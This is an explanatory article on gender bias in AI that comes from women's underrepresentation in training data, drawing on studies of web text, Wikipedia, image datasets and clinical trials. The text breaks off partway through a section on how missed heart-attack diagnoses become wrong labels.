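# Gender bias in AI from the underrepresentation of women in training data

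## What underrepresentation means and the harms it can cause

Gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how an AI system portrays women and men, or in how well it works for them. One source is training data, the text, pictures and records a system learns from. Women are underrepresented when their share of the data, or the range of material about them, falls short of a stated benchmark, such as women's share of the population or of an occupation.

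The harm can build up across many outputs or fall on one identifiable person. A chatbot that writes a hundred stories about engineers might make every engineer a man. Each story is harmless on its own, but together they give readers a false picture of who does the job. A triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency, might miss a woman's heart attack and leave her without treatment.

Real cases resemble both. UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality* reports that when Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara, asked a generative system for a story about a doctor and a nurse, it made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, and kept to stereotyped roles through all her further prompts. David Watkins, a consultant oncologist, entered identical cardiac symptoms for a man and a woman into the symptom checker of Babylon Health, a virtual GP service. Researchers call this kind of test, in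 which only the gender cues change, a gender-swap test. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11* reported that the app sent the man to an emergency department with information on heart attacks, and told the woman to see her GP in six hours, with information on panic attacks. Sharkey, in *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*, described the patient in the complaint as a 60-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. Neither account attributes the difference to a shortage of data on women. An accurate statistic that heart attacks are more common in men could produce the same bad advice.

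### Three kinds of gap

The simplest form of underrepresentation is a shortage of women in the data. Smith and Rustagi (2021) gave one cause in *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist*, an article for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*: some 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone. Any dataset built from phone use therefore starts out skewed toward men.

Having too few examples of a group can cause harm even when the group's share of the data matches its share of the population. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which 5% are pregnant. Even if the sample matched the population exactly, the model would be less reliable for pregnant patients because it would have fewer examples of them.

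Women can also appear often but in a narrow range of ways. Solène Delecourt, Douglas Guilbeault and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan examined large language models and content from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They found that women looked consistently younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories. Walsh, writing for the University of California, noted that the distortion was greatest in high-status, high-earning occupations. Adding more pictures of the same kind would increase the number of women without reducing that distortion.

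Data can also underrepresent women because nobody recorded the relevant facts about them. Medical researchers long treated the male body as the standard and left women out of trials, as Smith and Rustagi recounted in SSIR, and some left female animals out of studies of diseases that mostly affect females. Few city datasets record gender, so planners have little data on what women need from a bus route. A dataset can include equal numbers of women and men and still lack a relevant variable. The problem is milder when the facts exist but analysts publish only the average for everybody.

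### Sex, gender and the habit of two categories

Counting the women in a dataset requires a definition of "woman", which can be based on sex or gender. Sex is the biological category recorded in most health data. Gender is the social category, indicated on web pages by names, pronouns and titles. The two usually match, but a transgender woman may be listed as male in an old hospital file and described as female in a news article. Findings about sex do not necessarily apply to gender, or the reverse, so each study's findings should be reported using the study's own term.

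Most studies of either kind sort people into women and men, often for convenience. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did so because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose data they used as a benchmark, counts workers that way. They acknowledged that their method cannot measure how models represent non-binary people, neopronouns or gender-neutral identities.

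The habit affects results about women too. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used word lists to detect gender and discarded any generated text that contained terms for both genders or for neither. On that measure, a model that avoided gender in nine stories out of ten and made the tenth character a man would score the same as one that made all ten characters men, though few readers would call the two equally biased.

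### How a model learns from examples

A language model learns from examples, so it can associate engineers with men without anyone programming that rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual training procedure, called deep learning. A model is a network of simple connected units, and each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. The training program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

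For a language model the first stage is pretraining, in which the task is to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. A small calculation shows how a skew gets in. Suppose that in sentences about an engineer the next pronoun is "he" 80 times in 100 and "she" 20 times, and that the model gives "he" the probability *q*. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came, so the average penalty is

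−(0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)),

which is smallest at *q* = 0.8. The model does best by copying the imbalance. If it then always writes its likeliest word, it will write "he" every time, and 80% in the data becomes 100% in the stories. An output more skewed than the data behind it is called bias amplification.

Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, as with mathematics and code. This stage uses far less data than pretraining and adjusts tendencies the model already has, but the new examples may also be skewed.

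Two studies could trace a gender skew through pretraining and post-training because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Thaler and colleagues found that only 28 of 220 occupations in the first OLMo's pretraining corpus appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. The base model reproduced that pattern and slightly exaggerated it. The fine-tuning data also leaned male, but less steeply, at 61% to 39%. After post-training, the model wrote about many more women, but the increase was smallest in traditionally male jobs.

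Gadhia and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo 3, a later model. They asked for stories about workers of unstated gender, and by the end of post-training the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, however, and the order of jobs by their share of women stayed largely the same.

However, in a preliminary check, the OLMo 3 base model already made more characters female than US employment figures would predict for nearly all of the 84 occupations. Whatever the cause, pretraining does not always lead a language model to underrepresent women. Both studies used 7-billion-parameter models from a single family, which limits how far their findings extend to the largest commercial systems.

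### Faults that more data on women would not fix

Suresh and Guttag open their framework with a hypothetical example of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack model has a higher false negative rate for women, meaning it misses a larger share of their true cases. She retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. Her co-worker is building a tool that predicts a candidate's suitability from a CV, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants. The tool scores women lower. He also adds more examples of women, but the tool doesn't improve because the raters had marked women down in those examples too.

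Suresh and Guttag put this in terms of functions. A sampling function *s* picks people from the population. Two further functions, *r* and *t*, turn the real qualities of those people into recorded features and recorded labels, a label being the answer that the model learns to predict. Collecting more data changes *s* alone. If the fault lies in *r* or *t*, each new record passes through the same faulty step. The framework has seven sources of harm, and they call for different repairs:

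| Source of bias | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The records are accurate, and the world they describe is unequal | Deliberate over- or under-sampling |
| Representation | Some group has too few examples | More data on that group |
| Measurement, including labels | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a poorer one for some groups | Changing what people record, and how |
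| Aggregation | One model assumes that the same signs mean the same thing in everyone | A model that allows for group differences |
| Learning | The training objective sacrifices rarer cases | A different objective |
| Evaluation | An unrepresentative test or a single average conceals a failure | Better tests, with separate scores for each group |
| Deployment | People use the system in ways its builders did not plan for | Helping users weigh the output against other information |

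The second row of the table describes underrepresentation in the strict sense. People often use "biased data" to cover all of the first three rows, and the categories overlap in practice. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems, exposed their failures on darker-skinned women by scoring each group separately, a method called disaggregated evaluation.

Historical bias is the hardest kind of bias to settle by measurement. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, uses image searches for "CEO" as its example. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 CEOs were women. A page of results with 5% women would match that figure but fall far below women's share of the population. Google did raise the proportion of women in its results, but data alone could not determine whether it should.

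Credit records contain both historical bias and measurement bias. Smith and Rustagi wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that early lenders judged applicants by gender and marital status, and that women had less extensive financial histories by the time the rules became more neutral. Even if a lender's data were accurate and included as many women as men, a model trained on it could still give women lower credit limits. Past limits reflect how banks treated women and are a poor measure of whether women repay.

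The researcher in the imaginary heart-attack example succeeded because her labels were correct, but a real researcher would have to check for label bias. Medical datasets commonly record who received a diagnosis, and model builders use that as a stand-in for who had the disease. Where doctors miss heart attacks in women, the records list those women as healthy, so adding more such records would add more wrong labels. Testing the model on patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the model's predictions would match the doctors' mistakes.

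Research on medical images classifies disparities differently but reaches the same conclusion. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) separates disparities in how common a disease is in each group, in how it presents, and in how people annotate the images, and argues that a method that works against one of these can be useless against another. Its successor, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), gives an example of the second kind, in which patients in different places have ultrasound scans at different stages of disease because referral policies are inconsistent. It argues that every method for reducing bias depends on assumptions about what caused the bias, some of them ethical. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt any general method for "debiasing" a dataset.

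### Representational and allocative harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named the two kinds of harm shown by the engineer stories and the missed heart attack, in a paper called "The problem with bias: from allocative to representational harms in machine learning". *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits them with the field's first discussion of allocative harms.

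Crawford presented the distinction to a large technical audience that year in a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, an allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource. Her hypothetical example was a bank whose AI keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, even if no one loses a resource. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women.

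Crawford's framework divides representational harm into subtypes, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists underrepresentation among them, along with stereotyping and denigration. The literature therefore uses the word for both a property of the data and a harm in the output. As OLMo 3 shows, the number of women in the data does not reliably predict the number in the output.

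The two kinds of harm overlap. The same survey classes a system's failure to recognise people accurately as a representational harm, but failing to recognise a woman's heart attack can deprive her of treatment, which is an allocative harm. Skewed associations can also lead employers to refuse applicants. Amazon, for example, scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Crawford's example came from Latanya Sweeney, who found in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement when looking up an applicant may reject them.

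Allocative harm gets more attention than representational harm, partly because refused loans are easier to count than stereotypes. Most mathematical definitions of fairness concern decisions like loan approvals. There is no agreed standard for a system free of representational harm, and Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality guided attempts to make a system neutral.

### The claim that 44% of AI systems show gender bias

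Writing on this subject very often cites the finding that about 44% of the AI systems in one study showed gender bias. According to UN Women, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership analysed 133 systems across industries for that study. Donzel (2026) used the figure in the headline *44% of AIs contain gender bias* and called the study recent.

The original is the 2021 SSIR article by Smith and Rustagi, who both worked at the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership. They wrote that they had analysed "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards, of which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. The retelling left out the word "biased", which changes the meaning. The 133 systems came from the Center's public tracker, *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which collects only documented examples of bias and invites readers to send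 in more.

The figure is thus a share of known bias cases. It supports the claim that gender comes up often when people document bias in AI, in many industries, though even that depends on where investigators chose to look. It provides almost no evidence of how common gender bias is in AI systems in general. If 10,000 systems were in use, the 59 would make up 0.6% of them, and the true share with a gender bias could be anything from there to nearly all. The list also predates today's chatbots, and the article doesn't break down the 59 by cause, so readers can't tell how many arose from missing data on women.

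The article's finer percentages deserve caution too. It reports that 61.5% of the gender-biased systems allocated resources unfairly and that 28.2% reinforced stereotypes, but no whole number of systems out of 59 gives either figure. Both fit a total of 117, a number that does not appear in the article. To estimate how common gender bias is, researchers would have to list systems before knowing which were biased, then run the same test on all of them.

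## How often and how women appear in web text, news and pictures

Text about a woman reaches a language model in four steps. Someone writes about her, a website keeps the page, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects it, and a filter lets it into the training corpus. Text about women can be lost at any step. Most of the shortfall researchers have measured arises at the first step, and one common kind of filter removes more text about men than about women.

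### Who gets written about

The Global Media Monitoring Project (GMMP), the longest-running count of women in the news, began in 1995. Every five years, monitors record the people who appear, speak or are mentioned in a sample of one day's news. On 6 May 2025, teams in more than 90 countries went through about 30,000 items from newspapers, radio, television and news websites, according to *GMMP 2025 Urges Bold New Strategy for Media Gender Equality* (2025) by WACC, the Christian communication-rights organisation that runs the project. The project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025) reports that women made up 26% of the people in print and broadcast news, up from 17% in 1995. Only two points of that nine-point rise came in the second half of the period. The figure for news websites was slightly higher.

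A single day's news can be unrepresentative, but the choice of day probably matters little to the world average. The biggest story on 6 May 2025 was the election of a new pope, in which all the electors and likely candidates were men. The result was still within one percentage point of the figure from 2020, when the news was very different.

Women made up about 40% of the people in North American news, compared with 19% in Asia and in the Middle East, where the share has fallen since 1995. An English-language corpus that relied heavily on American news would therefore include a higher share of women than the world average.

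Women also appeared in a narrower range of roles, mostly giving eyewitness accounts or popular opinion. WACC reported that they served as spokespeople or expert commentators in fewer than one story in four. A model trained on this material would have fewer examples of women explaining what caused a flood than of women describing one.

The reporter's gender explains only a little of the gap. According to UN Women, women now write or present 41% of traditional news stories. Women make up 29% of the people in stories by women and 24% in stories by men. If women reported every story and included women at the same rate, the share would still be 29%.

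Wikipedia has an outsized influence on language models because developers have long treated it as an example of good text. BERT, an early language model, learned only from Wikipedia and a collection of books. On 20 June 2026, WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing articles about women, counted 435,186 biographies of women among the 2,135,812 on English Wikipedia. That is 20.38%, up from about 15.5% in October 2014.

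Women's share of biographies on English Wikipedia rises slowly because most new biographies are also about men. Women accounted for 28% of the biographies the site gained in 2025, and for between 24% and 30% in every year since 2017. If women's share of new biographies stays at 28%, their share of all biographies can approach 28% but never pass it.

Most of Wikipedia's contributors are men. Dolan (2026), in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*, estimated that men make up 80% to 84% of contributors, and *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* put their share of editors at about 85% to 90%. These figures don't prove that male editors cause the gender gap in biographies, since editors depend on newspapers and books that already cover men more than women.

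### Keeping, linking and crawling

Wikipedia editors may delete or refuse a page that someone else has written. When Donna Strickland won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, she had no Wikipedia page because an editor had earlier decided that her work did not meet the site's standard of notability. Dolan described past research in which female academics' pages were shorter than men's, gave more space to their families, and were nominated for deletion more often.

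A crawler finds pages by following links, so it is more likely to miss a page that few others link to. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* quotes the researcher Langrock, who found that a reader who follows links from any Wikipedia article is much less likely to reach a woman artist than a man. This probably keeps few of Wikipedia's articles about women out of training data, because developers can download the whole encyclopedia at once. A similar gap in links would matter more on the rest of the web, but evidence about links there is scarce.

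Some developers let people choose the web pages for training data. OpenWebText, a corpus that imitates one of OpenAI's early datasets, consists of pages whose links received at least three upvotes on Reddit. Any skew in who votes on Reddit, or in what they like, therefore affects what the model is trained on.

### What the filters remove

Developers filter web text before training because it contains a great deal of spam, pornography and abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on English pages from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each, and used a program to find people's names and match them to Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, which records gender. The average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. They then counted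 the mentions each filter removed.

Two of the filters were word lists, which flag any sentence containing a listed word. Three were toxicity classifiers, small models that estimate how abusive a sentence is. The other two were quality filters, which keep a document if it resembles a trusted source. The table combines the paper's separate figures for Western and post-colonial people, and the last column is calculated from the others.

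| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
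| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Filters that look for harmful text lower women's share of the corpus only slightly, by about a third of a percentage point for the harshest word list. Quality filters raise it, by as much as three points. Stranisci and Hardmeier still concluded that filtering makes women's underrepresentation worse. They gave the quality filter results less weight because those filters are poor at finding harmful text. The OpenWebText filter, for example, kept 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged. This is a good reason not to use a quality filter as a safety measure, but it doesn't change how often women appear in the filtered text.

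Word lists change which women remain in the data. The words that the Shutterstock list caught most often included "sex", "porn" and "nude". Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations for Western women in the sample. Many developers would want to remove that material, but a list that flags every sentence containing "sex" will also flag a report on sex discrimination. One of the most common matches on the HateBase list, which is meant to catch hate speech, was "married to".

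The experiment can only detect people who are in Wikipedia's databases, where men outnumber women about four to one, so it doesn't measure how often web text mentions other women, such as a nurse in a local newspaper. Women's 21.5% share before filtering is close to their share of biographies on English Wikipedia, which suggests that a woman with a page gets about as many mentions on the web as a man with one. No one outside the companies knows which filters shape the largest commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't describe such filtering.

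### How to count women in a corpus

The simplest way to compare mentions of men and women in text is to count pronouns. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of documents that contain "he", "him", "his" or "himself", and divided it by the share that contain "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". In Common Crawl the shares were 47.9% and 26.6%, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.2 in OpenWebText2, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit, 2.7 in English Wikipedia and 3.8 in Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. Google's report on its PaLM model gave 30% and 14% for the training data, a ratio of about 2.1.

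These counts are simple to make but easy to misread. A document that uses "he" once counts as much as a biography that uses it 300 times. Older writing often uses "he" for a person of either sex, as in "a driver must carry his licence", and a program will count that sentence as male even though it doesn't refer to a particular man.

In English web text, gendered nouns are more evenly split than pronouns. Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, counted words such as "man", "woman", "father" and "mother" in 55 languages. In 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, feminine nouns were slightly more common than masculine ones, at 0.120% of all words compared with 0.115%. In the same archive, "he" appears in 1.8 times as many documents as "she".

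Esiobu and colleagues found that "female" appears in more documents than "male" in most of their corpora. In Common Crawl, for example, 3.5% of documents contain "female" and 2.7% contain "male". The researchers suspected that writers treat men as the default and mention gender mainly when someone departs from it. If so, a higher count of "female" could be a result of stereotyping, as when a writer specifies "female engineer" because they expect engineers to be men.

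The gender balance also varies by type of text. In Muller and colleagues' English samples, feminine nouns were nearly twice as common as masculine ones in sentences from Wikimedia projects, but masculine nouns were more common in news. In Lithuanian, masculine nouns were more common in news and feminine nouns in Common Crawl. A change in a corpus's he-to-she ratio may therefore mean only that its developers added more news.

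Comparisons between languages are even riskier. The Spanish word *padres* can mean "fathers" or "parents", and the Vietnamese *ba* can mean "father" or "three", so a program that matches words without context counts the "three" in a Vietnamese price or date as a mention of a father. Translators also introduce gender. An English headline about a shark that injured a 13-year-old didn't give the victim's gender, but the Spanish and Catalan versions described the victim as a boy. For these reasons, Muller and colleagues warned against comparing their percentages across languages.

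To learn how a corpus describes women, researchers count co-occurrence, meaning how often two kinds of word appear near each other. The earlier finding that few occupations in OLMo's pretraining corpus leaned female came from such a count. Nearness is a poor guide to meaning, since "she asked the doctor" puts "she" near "doctor" without indicating the doctor's gender. Gadhia and colleagues instead used a language classifier to judge the gender associated with each mention of an occupation in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. This method is slower, and the classifier may introduce its own stereotypes.

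### Underrepresented compared with what?

Whether women's 20% share of Wikipedia's biographies is too low depends on what it is compared with. Half of humanity is female, but Wikipedia also covers centuries in which few women could hold the positions that made people notable. In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, a 2025 essay for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, Koren tried to estimate what the share should be.

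Koren counted the women on lists of the most important topics, which Wikipedia's editors maintain. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 articles, 10.2% of the 1,955 people on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000. The share rises as the standard of importance falls, and it would reach about 50% on a list of all 117 billion people who have ever lived. Koren estimated the shares in between by adding roughly five percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of people. By this estimate, a little over 25% of English Wikipedia's roughly 2 million biographies should be of women, which makes the shortfall about five points instead of the 30 points measured against 50%.

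Koren called the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific", and the result does depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Between the two longest lists, women's share rose by 6.6 points while the number of people grew 7.5 times, which is a rate of about 7.5 points per tenfold increase. If the share kept rising at that rate, the benchmark for today's English Wikipedia would be

16.8 + 7.5 × log₁₀(2,135,812 / 14,645) ≈ 33%.

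The method is also partly circular because Wikipedia's editors chose the people on the lists. If they undervalue women's achievements, the benchmark will be too low. Still, Koren is right that 50% is a strange target for a record of who held power in the past. Even to reach 25%, English Wikipedia would need about 47 years if it repeated its 2025 growth every year.

Sport accounts for much of the gender gap in Wikipedia's biographies of younger people. In a 2023 analysis by Andrew Gray, included on Women in Red's project page, women made up 24.5% of living people born in the 1990s who had a biography, but 50.5% when athletes were excluded. Athletes made up about 85% of that age group, and only a fifth of them were women. Among people born in the 1940s, excluding athletes raised women's share only from 19.3% to 22.7%. The shortage of women therefore has different causes in the two age groups,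 and writing about more women scientists would do little to reduce it in the younger one.

When the comparison is limited to one profession, women can be more likely than men to have a Wikipedia page. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed 5,825 biology professors at 146 leading American research universities and searched for each on Wikipedia. Dolan reported that 9.36% of the women had a page, compared with 7.47% of the men. Men were significantly better covered until 2018, and the pattern reversed in 2022. Much of the change came from deliberate effort. Editors from Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of these women created since 2015. Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics had found men about twice as likely as women to have a page.

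Among those with a page, the men had more publications and citations on average, and Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar took this to mean that the bar is now higher for men. The history is less certain than the present-day figures because the list leaves out anyone who had retired or quit by 2024. In *Women in blue?*, Bayer and Czarking0 reviewed a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany that had a similar result. Women in science and engineering were more likely than their male colleagues to have a page on German Wikipedia, though there was no difference in other subjects.

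Women are 36% of American biology professors but 41% of those with a page, so they are overrepresented relative to their profession. Men still have more of the pages, 278 to 197. A model trained on these pages learns from more examples of male biologists than female ones, and it has no list of professors to compare them with.

### Pictures

Models that create or interpret images learn from pictures paired with captions. The largest detailed count of people in such a dataset covers LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a program to draw a box around every person it detected, then discarded boxes too small to judge. That left almost 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three AI models labelled the apparent gender of the people in a sample of the boxes.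 The researchers then trained a classifier, mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, and used it to label the rest.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The rest showed people of both genders or had unclear gender. Men outnumbered women by about 1.2 to 1, a much smaller imbalance than the pronoun ratios in text. However, a person in a photograph is a very different unit from a document containing "he".

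Two people checked 648 of the images and found none in which the classifier had misclassified a man as a woman or the reverse. When most of the person was hidden, the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing. This could make the count more stereotyped than the images are, for example if a figure in overalls was classified as a man.

Pictures of women and men differ in subject as well as number. Girrbach and colleagues generated a description of each person and looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. For white men these included ice hockey, management and ageing, and for white women, beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. The difference in ageing fits Delecourt and her co-authors' finding that women look younger than men online. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. Among captions with a positive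 or negative tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

Girrbach and colleagues also counted how often words for social roles appeared in the captions of pictures of men and women, using words from a 2024 study of image searches by Guilbeault and colleagues. For a word such as "sailor", they took every caption that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the proportion that showed women. Leaving out pictures that showed both removed few of them, because only 17% of the images with people include a man and a woman together. A caption describes the whole picture, so when the picture shows only men, the model can connect the word only with men.

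## What health data leave out about women

A fact about a patient reaches a dataset only if she seeks care or joins a study, and somebody runs the right test and records the result. Women go missing from the data at each step, though how many varies greatly between diseases.

The main kinds of health data differ in who decides what goes into them. In a clinical trial, researchers choose the participants and the measurements. Hospital and family-doctor records are a by-product of care, so they contain only the tests a clinician ordered. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that clinics use diagnosis codes for billing, not research. Scans come from the same clinics and have the same gaps as the records. Disease registries list people after a diagnosis, so they leave out anyone whose doctor missed the disease. Biobanks hold samples and health data from volunteers, and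 fitness trackers collect data from the people who wear them.

### Women's share of trial participants

The past exclusion of women from trials still limits the data. A 1993 law requires the US National Institute of Mental Health to report on the inclusion of women (NIMH, 2025). In *Towards equitable AI for women's health*, Schor, Caolo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US has only about 30 years of usable data on women's health. Women's share of participants in trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs rose slowly, from 19.5% in 1990–1994 to 33.6% in 2015–2018, according to *Lipid Lowering Therapy Utilization and Lipid Goal Attainment in Women*.

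A trial underrepresents women when their share of its participants is lower than their share of the people with the disease. Researchers measure this with the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which divides the first share by the second. A ratio of 1 is proportional, and anything from 0.8 to 1.2 usually counts as adequate. Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, calculated the ratio for 1,079 trials with 1.4 million participants, 41% of them women. The patient shares below are US figures, but the ratios use patient shares for each trial's own region.

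| Disease | Women's share of US patients | Median ratio in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 65% | 0.59 |
| Coronary heart disease | 43% | 0.66 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (heart attack and unstable angina) | 34% | 0.71 |
| Stroke | 57% | 0.74 |
| Heart failure | 45% | 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 44% | 0.90 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 57% | 1.30 |
| Obesity | 51% | 1.44 |

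*Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* (Bley, Mathez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,593 heart trials published from 2018 to 2024 and found similar results overall. Women made up 38.5% of participants, and the median ratio was 0.77. The ratio was lowest, at 0.57, for ischaemic heart disease, which includes heart attacks. Neither review found a significant change in the ratio over the full period it covered.

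Studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Bley and colleagues disagree about atrial fibrillation, for which Bley and colleagues put the ratio of women's share of trial participants to their share of patients near 0.8. Different estimates of women's share of patients may explain much of the disagreement. For a trial with 39% women, the ratio is 0.60 if women are 65% of patients, but 0.78 if they are half. Rivera and colleagues took their patient figures from several sources of uneven quality, and they acknowledged that this makes diseases harder to compare.

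Pooling trials can also change the share of women in the data. The typical pulmonary hypertension trial had nearly three women for every man, yet women made up only 28% of participants overall because some large trials enrolled mostly men. A developer who merged the data would end up with a mostly male dataset, even though most people with the disease are women.

Rivera and colleagues listed several reasons women don't take part in trials, including caring duties, travel, and rules that keep out women who are or might become pregnant. Upper age limits matter too, because women tend to develop heart disease later than men. But most trials don't report whom they invited, so it is unclear how often women refused and how often nobody asked them.

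A model that learns to predict medical events from trial data may get slightly fewer positive examples from women than their enrolment suggests. *A comprehensive analysis of female participation in cardiovascular trials* covered 115 trials by one research network. In 33 of the 46 trials with the necessary data, women made up a smaller share of the patients who had the event under study than of all participants. On average, women were 26.2% of the patients who had the event, against an expected 28.5%.

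Other fields look better than cardiology. Borfitz (2025), in *Making Sense of Sex in Clinical Trials*, reported that in roughly two-thirds of the main trials behind US drug approvals, women's share of participants now matches or exceeds their share of the disease burden, though one scientist she interviewed said progress had stalled since 2015. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* covers the 46 new drugs the agency approved that year. Women made up 45% of participants in trials of heart, blood, kidney and endocrine drugs, and 55% in trials of autoimmune, inflammatory and lung drugs. Among drugs meant for both sexes, women's share ranged from 9% for a gonorrhoea treatment to 99% for a breast cancer drug.

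The same document puts women at 36% of participants in cancer trials, which looks like a mistake. Its figures for the individual drugs give a share of about 56%, even without the two drugs that companies tested only in women. Also excluding the breast cancer drug, whose trial participants were 99% women, lowers the share to about 45%.

Trials can enrol women without analysing their results separately. Bley and colleagues checked 632 of their trial reports and found that 98.8% stated how many women and men took part, but only 39.9% considered sex or gender when analysing the main outcomes. Of the reports that covered side effects, 2.6% separated them by sex or gender. Someone building a model from published results would usually know how many women were in a trial but not how the drug affected women in particular.

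### Who gets a test and a diagnosis

Outside trials, a patient's data depend on what a clinician suspects. In *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024) gave each surgeon an online description of a patient having a heart attack after an operation, with the patient's gender assigned at random. In the 205 responses, surgeons recognised the heart attack in 55.6% of the male cases and 32.0% of the female ones. They ordered heart tests for 94% of the men and 76% of the women. A written case is easier to misdiagnose than a real patient, so the percentages may not carry over to hospitals, but random assignment makes gender the likely cause of the gap.

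Evidence from real patients mostly points the same way. *Demonstrating Rosa* (2020) reports that University of Leeds researchers found women with a final diagnosis of STEMI, a severe type of heart attack, were 59% more likely than men to be misdiagnosed. *Mitigating Sex Bias in Audio Data-driven COPD and COVID-19 Breathing Pattern Detection* (2024) cites research in which women with respiratory illness were about 16% more likely to go without breathing tests, and doctors underdiagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 30% more often in women.

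Some of the most striking figures are weaker than they look. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* used US survey data from 2001 to 2020 and found that women's odds of having undiagnosed angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) were 2.61 times men's. But it counted people who reported the symptoms and no diagnosis, and some of them may not have had heart disease. Norris and Mulvagh (2024), in *Looking After HER HEART; Let's Talk About Women's Heart Health*, cite a Canadian report that heart attack symptoms go unrecognised in half of women, but they give no figure for men, so the number can't show a gap between the sexes.

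Some evidence suggests that medical staff do not always treat women's symptoms as less urgent than men's. In a Dutch study of urgent primary care, *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, staff gave a high urgency code to 60.4% of women with chest pain and 57.0% of men, a difference that could be due to chance. In two earlier Dutch studies, about 8% of women with chest pain had acute coronary syndrome, compared with 14% of men, so staff were, if anything, more cautious with women. Data from those clinics might contain little of the bias that a model would learn from data collected elsewhere.

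### How a missed heart attack becomes a wrong label

When doctors miss a heart attack, the records list the patient as not having had one, and a simple calculation shows how far that can mislead a model. If doctors rarely record heart attacks that didn't happen, then

recorded rate = true rate × share of true cases that doctors recognise.

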